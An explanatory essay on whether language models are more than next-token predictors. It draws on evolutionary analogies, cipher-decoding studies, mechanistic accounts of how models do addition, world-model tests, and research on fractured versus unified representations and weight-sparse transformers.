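Alexander describes a person as the product of two nested processes, evolution and learning. Evolution shaped the human genome by favouring survival and reproduction. Since the genome can't specify everything a person needs to know, evolution also supplied algorithms for learning from experience. He considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. The resulting brain can do arithmetic, and someone adding two numbers thinks about carrying the one, not about having children or predicting sensations.

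He then matches each level to something in AI:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, favouring reproduction | Companies, seeking profit |
| Learning | Predicting sense data | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of tigers, methods of addition | Knowledge and methods acquired from text |
| How the parts carry it out | Doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | A rotated curve that tracks line length |

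A simpler, popular version of the argument holds that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" is like calling a person "just a survival-and-reproduction machine". Alexander points out that this is slightly off, because it compares the learning process in models with evolution, the outer process in people. Next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sense data, and the company that trains the model corresponds to evolution. This correction agrees with the earlier conclusion that lifetime learning is the closer counterpart to training.

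The corrected version of the analogy depends on a theory of how the brain learns, whereas hardly anyone doubts that selection for reproduction produced people who can do algebra. The popular version is therefore safer for showing that a system can do things unlike the criterion that shaped it. But Alexander overstates it when he claims that every human faculty can be explained through its effects on survival and reproduction. Some abilities, probably including algebra, are by-products.

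### Adaptation-executers

The evolutionary half of the argument comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), where the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In a passage that LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes, they explain that natural selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to a specific situation. Selection can only preserve traits that worked for earlier generations, and organisms go on using them when conditions change.

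Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste buds to show that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness. Sugar and fat were scarce 50,000 years ago, so a liking for them helped people survive. Calories are now plentiful and often harmful, but ice cream still tastes good. Yudkowsky also compares an adaptation to a screwdriver, whose cause, structure and effects are different things. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose isn't in the metal, and the screwdriver won't change shape to fit a different screw.

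A model similarly carries out computations that lowered the loss on its training text, whether or not they suit a new prompt. But a system that executes adaptations can still pursue an objective. A chess program only executes instructions, but those instructions calculate the value of each position and choose the best move. Whether a system represents its objective depends on its structure.

Language models also differ from products of evolution, such as taste buds, in a way that favours the critics. A model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is exactly what pretraining scored, while people don't routinely estimate how many descendants they will have. A pretrained model is a next-token predictor at its output, and the dispute is over whether it is anything more.

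### What the argument establishes

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights according to the probabilities they give to the next token.
2. Selection shaped people according to how well they reproduced, yet people do arithmetic by methods that have nothing to do with reproduction.
3. The criterion that shapes a system therefore doesn't have to be what the system's inner workings are about.
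4. So we can't infer from a model's training on next-token prediction that it does nothing inside except look up which tokens tend to follow which.

Training a model to predict tokens does not imply that it does nothing but predict. One could object that gradient descent leaves less room for anything else than selection does, because it corrects a model at every token, while selection controls people only loosely. But the correction depends only on the final probabilities, not on how the model computes them. The line-break mechanism, for example, predicts a token by comparing two lengths.

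The argument can't show that any particular model reasons or understands, because it applies equally to the transformer with no layers, which is just a table of token pairs. Alexander goes further when he writes that the thought processes of both people and AIs look like "good, normal thinking". That claim needs evidence about particular mechanisms, and the evidence on addition is mixed, since Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a method that works but differs from the one it described.

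He also expects a model's inner workings to resemble a person's world-model. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds the qualification that language models imitate people's compressed picture of the world rather than the physical world itself, because they learn from text that people wrote.

Some of the disagreement is about words. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what these models do and finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. Shanahan and Alexander could agree about everything that happens inside a model and still disagree about whether to call it prediction.

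Grzankowski and colleagues, who are philosophers, object to calling a model "just" a next-token predictor because this leaves too much unexplained. They compare the description to the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only things that selection acts on. How genes are copied doesn't explain how they work together in an organism, and a rule for adding one token at a time doesn't explain how a model composes a coherent paragraph. Their main example is less convincing. They ask why a model trained to answer questions about baseball can't explain how to whisk an egg, but a critic can answer that it learned to predict text about baseball. Addition is a better example, because only an account of the mechanism can explain why suppressing certain features in a model changed the last digit of its answer but not the tens digit.

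*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that what people call reasoning is a feature of the format of a model's output, unrelated to the logic of the system that produces it. It illustrates this by describing a language model as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The model repeatedly applies the same function to the text so far. This description is accurate, but it doesn't limit what the function can compute. An ordinary computer also applies fixed rules repeatedly to its current state, and it can carry out a proof that way.

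### Signs of the objective in behaviour

Even if a model does more than predict the next token, its training objective can affect how well it does other things. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction). They too draw on biology, noting that Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. If the problem a species had to solve helps predict its abilities, the problem a language model was trained to solve may do the same.

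They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct decoding. The best-known version, rot-13, uses a shift of 13, and people use it online to hide puzzle solutions.

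Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which scores each possible answer like this:

score = P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

In one test sentence, the correct decoding ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead. The two words differ by one letter in code as well. With invented numbers, suppose that a model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher gives the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the answer is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" has a probability of 0.1 at this point in a sentence and "owl" only 0.0001. The scores are:

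owl: 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009

own: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The product for the wrong word is 11 times as large. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, the 0.01 would be zero and "owl" would have the larger product, however improbable the word was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models multiplied these numbers, not that they do.

For the main test, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. In one they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and in the other they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences from rot-13, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When they asked it to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97 per cent if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it was shuffled. They also changed a single word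 in each original sentence, as with "owl". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the more probable word more often than the correct one.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common on the web, and GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on each of the other 22. It was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order (80 per cent) than into reverse alphabetical order (32 per cent), which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. It sorted numbers about equally well into ascending order (82 per cent) and descending order (80 per cent), which are about equally common.

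A system following the general procedure for shift ciphers would find a shift of two about as easy as a shift of one or three, so GPT-4 wasn't reliably following it. But a system that only produced plausible text would almost never decode a shuffled sentence, and GPT-4 decoded 13 per cent of them. It must have had some way of decoding rot-13, which competed with a tendency to produce likely sentences. People show a similar tendency when they overlook a misprint, so it doesn't by itself show that a system isn't reasoning. McCoy and colleagues claim only that these models find some tasks harder than others, not that they can't do them, and in most of their tests they asked for the answer without intermediate steps.

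The experiments also don't separate the training objective from the training text. A network gets more practice at common tasks whatever its objective, so the results for different shifts may come mainly from the text. The preference for probable answers is more closely connected to the objective, because pretraining directly rewards giving high probability to likely text.

### Ciphers with intermediate steps

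Newer models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether this removes the effect of probability. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, using all 25 shifts. For most shifts, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly without the steps, but its accuracy averaged 32 per cent across all shifts with them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent problem that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

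The model's accuracy was higher when the answer was a common word than when it was a nonsense string. It jumped at a shift of 13, which the model would have seen often in training. It fell as the shifts got larger, then rose again between 20 and 25. Moving a letter back 25 places gives the same result as moving it forward one, so the rise suggests that the model was taking the shorter route and making more errors when there were more steps. Memorised examples don't easily explain this rise, because shifts in the twenties are uncommon on the web. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning that was influenced by probability.

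McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems with a chain of thought. The cipher results from the three studies are:

| Model | What it decoded | Accuracy on least probable answers | Accuracy on most probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
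| GPT-4, answering directly | Sentences | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-4, writing out steps | Single words | 26% | 70% |
| o1-preview | Sentences | 47% | 92% |

o1-preview, which was trained to reason, was far more accurate than GPT-4 answering directly, but the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers didn't shrink. It was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1-preview.

The effect of task frequency did shrink. On the original tests, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. However, its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown up, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12, except when the answers were highly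 probable. It was almost as accurate at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent), but it used far more tokens when working with the second letters.

Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview came out in 2024, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how current models perform. The harder sorting test still shows that a near-perfect score can hide the effect.

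*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding from tests on deterministic games that the models' apparent reasoning is largely a by-product of following high-probability outputs. Their performance collapsed even when they could interact with the game. They stuck to a single course of action and succeeded only if it happened to be the solution. Sticking to one course is good evidence that the models weren't searching for alternatives. But a model that had worked out the right move would also give it a high probability, so following probable outputs doesn't rule out reasoning. The cipher studies avoid this problem because they used a separate, older model, GPT-2, to measure how probable each answer was.

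### What later training changes

Developers don't optimise deployed models for prediction alone. In reinforcement learning, the quantity to increase is the average reward:

expected reward = Σ P(response) × reward for that response

This can conflict with prediction. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts in a collection correctly give Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30 per cent wrongly give Sydney. The best predictor of these texts gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If developers then reward only the correct answer, training pushes the model towards Canberra:

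| Probability of Canberra | Expected reward | Loss on the original texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.39 |

The model now predicts the texts less accurately but gives better answers. It still produces a probability for every token, but these probabilities now determine what the model itself will write, rather than estimating what a writer would have put next. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the shift from only minimising prediction error to maximising reward may be one of the main reasons for o1's improved reasoning.

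Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer in their view, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable account of their function, but it implies that a model with only pretraining is still a next-token predictor. Alexander's argument covers that model too, because it concerns how a system works, not what it is for.

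Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. This counts against the view of some critics that later training is an extra layer on top of a machine that still basically runs on prediction. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics. Separate filters block some of its answers in the official app, but later training also put part of the censorship in the weights. Outside groups have removed much of that part by training the model further or editing it, while largely preserving its other abilities.

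A deployed product can also include tools that the model calls by writing the right tokens. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So the training objective doesn't determine what the system can do, even when the model still generates one token at a time.

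It is harder to tell how much a model's mechanisms change in later training. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up much more of the training. The results for o1-preview fit this conjecture, but OpenAI has not published the details of the model's training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for probable answers may have survived because the model drifts towards likely text as it writes each step, or because it favours a line of reasoning when its conclusion sounds plausible.

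## Are the mechanisms well organised or patchworks of shortcuts?

GPT-4's uneven results on shift ciphers suggest that it had separate methods for the shifts it had seen most often. Models might work this way even on tasks where they score well, because a large collection of narrow rules can give the same answers as a general method wherever the rules apply.

A simple objective could produce at least three kinds of mechanism. To add two numbers below 100, a model might use a compact general algorithm, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. It might use an intricate but organised mechanism, in which many parts each do a definite job in every sum. Or it might use a patchwork of narrow rules that each help with only some sums. Any of these could get all 10,000 sums right, so researchers have to look for other signs:

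| Mechanism | Effect of removing one part | Performance on unusual inputs | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact algorithm | Nearly all answers suffer | Similar to common inputs | Short |
| Intricate, organised mechanism | One step fails wherever the model uses it | Good if the same steps apply | Long, but each part has a clear role |
| Patchwork | Only the inputs that the rule covers suffer | Poor where few rules apply | A long list of cases |

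The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks intricate and organised, since the same rotation of a curve works for any line width. A model can also use a general calculation for one step and narrow rules for the next.

### Two accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a patchwork of shortcuts, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, without training them further on arithmetic. On prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one component with its output on a different problem and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two answers. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers produced the answer. This circuit accounted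 for 96 per cent of the model's performance and needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers.

Many of these neurons followed rules that people could recognise. One was most active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. No single rule has to find the answer. In this illustration, the range from 150 to 180 comes from the study and the other two rules are invented:

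| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts fell less, as one would expect from a patchwork. More neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the prompts it got wrong.

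Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the whole shape is a kind of helix:

representation of a = C × [a, and cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

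The matrix C places these nine quantities in the residual stream. A model can then add two numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. Take 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The line can distinguish 95 from 195, which has the same position on both circles.

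In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted different representations of the right one. The model's own representation raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary that also used nine numbers and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect.

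The main gap is in the middle of the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, but they could not find the neurons that do this. The helix also accounts less completely for other tasks, doing worse than the general-purpose summary on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 without a remainder, and solving x − a = 0.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but one describes individual neurons and the other describes the representation that those neurons read. Suppose that a neuron becomes active when this quantity is above 0.9:

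cos(36° × (sum − 5))

The cosine is 1 for sums ending in 5 and 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Someone studying it alone would record a narrow rule about last digits. A neuron that becomes active when cos(3.6° × (sum − 95)) is above 0.8 responds to sums from 85 to 105. It also responds to sums 100 higher or lower, unless it uses the line to exclude them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with approximations built from waves like these, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance with the real inputs.

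Switching off neurons doesn't settle the question either. If a model found the sum by one general calculation, and many neurons then each promoted a different range of answers, removing a few of those neurons would still harm only some answers. Researchers still disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic features are only one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their algorithm might be one of several in use, since the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other models. Llama 3.1 was also much more accurate, answering 98 per cent of sums correctly, against 80.5 per cent for GPT-J and 77.2 per cent for Pythia.

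All these models read numbers up to several hundred as single tokens, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. Models that read one digit at a time may add differently.

### Maps, orbits and board games

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York had learned a coherent street map. The models almost always proposed turns that a driver could really make. A model with a coherent map should also allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same junction, and different ones after routes that lead to different junctions. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass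 over others.

The models also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours, which is typical of a patchwork. Models trained on random journeys developed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones. The problem therefore came partly from the training data, which seldom showed what to do after a wrong turn.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, applies a similar idea to physics. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

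force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The formulas they recovered looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is good evidence that the model had not organised its knowledge around that law, but it doesn't show that the model used a patchwork of shortcuts to predict orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that traced ellipses accurately might not need to represent forces.

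In both experiments, researchers inferred a model's internal organisation from its outputs. Li and colleagues instead looked inside a transformer they had trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had come to represent the positions of the pieces. According to a later analysis, the model works out these positions with a large collection of local rules, so a well-organised representation can evidently come from a disorganised computation. One of the rules applies when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied.

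### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training tends to produce badly organised networks even when the outputs are perfect. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis and cite the Othello and arithmetic results as support. A representation is fractured if it uses separate mechanisms where one would do, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the foliage in the background. The ideal alternative is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

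Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated or combined the chosen networks, occasionally adding neurons and connections. Users could publish their pictures for others to breed further.

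These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Their only inputs are positions, so researchers can draw each neuron's activity across the whole picture and see how the network builds the image. Kumar and colleagues chose a network that draws a skull and rewrote it as a standard layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then reset its weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent on the colour of every pixel in the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original.

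In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the shape of the skull and to its eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the output. The networks for a butterfly and an apple differed in similar ways. The Picbreeder apple had separate parts for its stem and body, while the trained version mixed them.

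The researchers used weight sweeps to test how this difference affects the network's behaviour. In a sweep, they change one weight gradually, keep the others fixed, and redraw the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly produced distortions that broke the symmetry.

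A simple function shows how two networks with the same outputs can respond so differently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. Let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise. There are at least two ways to write the function:

unified: y = k × (relu(x) + relu(−x))

fractured: y = k₁ × relu(x) + k₂ × relu(−x)

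If all the constants are 1, the two versions give identical outputs, so no test on the original function could distinguish them. Raising k to 1.1 makes both arms of the V steeper and keeps the symmetry, while raising k₁ to 1.1 changes only the right arm. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that representations that match on every observation can differ under intervention.

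Kumar and colleagues chose sweeps that showed each type of network at its best, while trying to keep them representative, and they published the full set. A trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single weights, so they also swept random directions and found the same contrast. They found it again when they trained networks with a more conventional type of neuron. The difference between these particular networks therefore seems real.

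It is harder to say what caused the difference. People chose the parents in Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetrical pictures. They also had more reason to continue with a network if its offspring varied in interesting ways. Their choices therefore favoured networks that responded well to changes in their weights, which is close to what a weight sweep measures, whereas gradient descent only had to match one finished picture. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley supports this explanation. When they used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, the networks became much larger than the originals, so random mutation is not enough to produce tidy networks.

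The order of discovery may also matter. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent approached the finished picture directly.

The scale is very small compared with a language model. The paper examines three pictures, each drawn by its own network, and the network trained to draw the skull was given only one skull. A language model is trained on addition in many contexts, which favours reuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses the same feature in different contexts to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that enough varied examples could turn fractured representations into unified ones.

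Kumar and colleagues have only weak direct evidence about language models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different objects, or the words for animals may have disrupted a shared one. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that the fracture could remain after the errors disappear, as it does in the skull network, so only experiments inside the model can test the hypothesis.

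Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the 2025 paper, have since tested whether better organisation reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new tasks. They repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a pattern and then change it back, and checked whether the rest of the pattern survived. For the V-shaped function, they trained only on the right arm and measured the error on the left. Unified networks forgot much less, both on this function and when drawing pictures, provided that the changes suited their organisation and were not too large. The result for the V was almost guaranteed, because the researchers built the unified network by hand so that the two arms shared a weight. The picture experiments are more informative, although they still rely on Picbreeder networks.

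Independent work has not yet settled the role of the human selectors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and used AI models that can interpret images, instead of people, to choose the parents. But its aim was to recreate the conditions for open-ended discovery, not to reproduce the quality of the original networks' representations.

### When evolution produces order

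Natural selection produces both patchworks and well-organised structures. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who makes new things out of whatever is at hand. Unlike an engineer, evolution can't start again with a new plan and has to modify organisms that already work. Lungs, for example, evolved from part of the gut of early fish. Gradient descent also improves an existing system by small changes, so we might expect it to leave awkward arrangements in place if they work.

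Many organisms are nevertheless modular, with parts that have dense connections inside them and few connections to one another. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed one way this could arise in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated electronic circuits to calculate logical functions such as these, where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true:

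goal 1: (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

goal 2: (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually solved the problem with tangled wiring. When it kept switching between the two goals, they developed a separate module for each XOR and could adapt to the other goal with a few changes. Switching had this effect because the goals shared subproblems, and switching between goals with no common structure did not have it.

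Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another way to evolve modular networks in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013). They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. Selection for performance alone tended to produce non-modular networks. When selection also favoured fewer connections, modules appeared even though the task never changed. These networks also adapted faster to new tasks.

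Pretraining resembles the first of these conditions to some extent, because different texts call for different combinations of the same skills. But it mixes the texts together, so a model doesn't have to adapt repeatedly from one goal to the next. The basic next-token objective doesn't penalise the number of connections. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights, but that penalty can be as low for many small connections as for a few large ones.

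Evolution may also favour simple forms before selection acts. Iain Johnston and colleagues made this argument in *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* (2022), drawing on protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of gene regulation. Simple structures need fewer instructions, so many more genomes can produce them. Suppose that a genome has 20 letters, a simple shape depends on 5 of them and a complex shape depends on 15. The other letters can be anything, so the numbers of suitable genomes are:

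simple shape: 4¹⁵ ≈ 1.1 billion

complex shape: 4⁵ = 1,024

Random mutations are about a million times more likely to produce the simple shape than the complex one. Selection can still favour the complex shape, but only if mutation produces it.

Neural networks have a similar bias. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. The networks had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, which allows 2¹²⁸ different functions. Random weights produced simple functions, such as always giving the same answer, far more often than complicated ones. If gradient descent shares this bias, that helps explain why networks often learn a general pattern when a list of exceptions would fit the training examples equally well.

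But a simple function does not require a simple mechanism. The Picbreeder skull and its copy compute practically the same function, so they are equally simple by this measure, yet their internal organisation is completely different. The bias towards simple functions is therefore a much stronger reason to expect regular behaviour from a trained model than to expect well-organised parts.

### Can training be made to produce order?

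If a network's organisation depends on more than its objective, developers might be able to improve that organisation by changing the architecture or adding a second goal. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) returns to the comparison with Picbreeder and reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only in a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Fracture is therefore not inevitable under gradient descent. The study covers simple layered networks, so it does not identify the right range for a transformer.

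*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) keeps the architecture and adds a training goal. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress the main network's activity and reconstruct it. The main network is trained both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. When it learned to draw the butterfly, its neurons were visibly more orderly than those of a network trained in the usual way.

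That is close to what the extra goal directly rewards, so an experiment with a transformer is more informative. The task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97. With weight decay alone, one transformer learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve examples it had not seen, a delay known as grokking. In the best version, adding the autoencoder made the transformer generalise more than ten times faster, based on the median of eight runs. This counts only the transformer's training steps, not the autoencoder's training. The result suggests that encouraging regular representations can help a model find a general solution, at least when the task has a neat one.

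In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic restriction on language models, forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout the network. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model can't easily spread a computation over thousands of neurons. This resembles the penalty on connections in the retina experiment, except that the restriction is fixed.

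For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the sparse model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Switching off only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on them. Some of the reduction is expected because a sparse model has fewer connections to include. But models with circuits of very different sizes can still predict text about equally well, so the size of a dense model's circuits doesn't measure how complicated a mechanism the task requires.

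*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each individual weight has a role that people can describe. It uses sparse models for computer code and simple stories, with dense models for comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed this test, far more than in the dense ones.

These results show that training can produce more readable mechanisms, but they do not show that ordinary models already contain the same mechanisms in a less readable form. Gao and colleagues have a method that might connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their representations. The training requires a mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. Researchers could use the sparse model to suggest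 how the dense one works. They would still have to test each suggestion on the dense model, because two networks can exchange useful information without carrying out the same steps.

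## Does the history of training explain a mechanism?

The Picbreeder skull's orderly wiring may come from its ancestry. Language models also have a training history, but the experiments on addition, rhyme and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku all used the finished model. Naomi Saphra calls this approach "interpretability creationism" in her 2023 article of the same name in The Gradient. She argues that an explanation drawn only from a finished model may be a just-so story, like the tale of how the leopard got his spots.

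A finished model can contain structures that it doesn't use. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the model relied on it early in training and later stopped. It may have been needed for another structure to develop, just as sensitivity to light had to evolve before complex eyes. Or it may be a side effect that never mattered, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. A researcher who sees only the final checkpoint could mistake any of these for a working part.

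Saphra nearly made this mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that differed in how well they handled unfamiliar text. Within a cluster, a path between two models' weights did not cross a region of high loss. The researchers suspected that training had trapped the models in separate valleys. But the models in the worse cluster might just have been slower, and would have reached the better one with more training. When the researchers looked at earlier checkpoints, they found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time. Some other models did move to the better cluster, so the valleys trapped many models but not all.

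### Spandrels and ratchets

Biologists have argued about the same problem for decades. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a use for each. The title of their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, refers to a church in Venice whose dome rests on round arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on round arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted spandrels in order to display the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists seldom gave up on adaptive explanations, because they replaced each discredited use with another.

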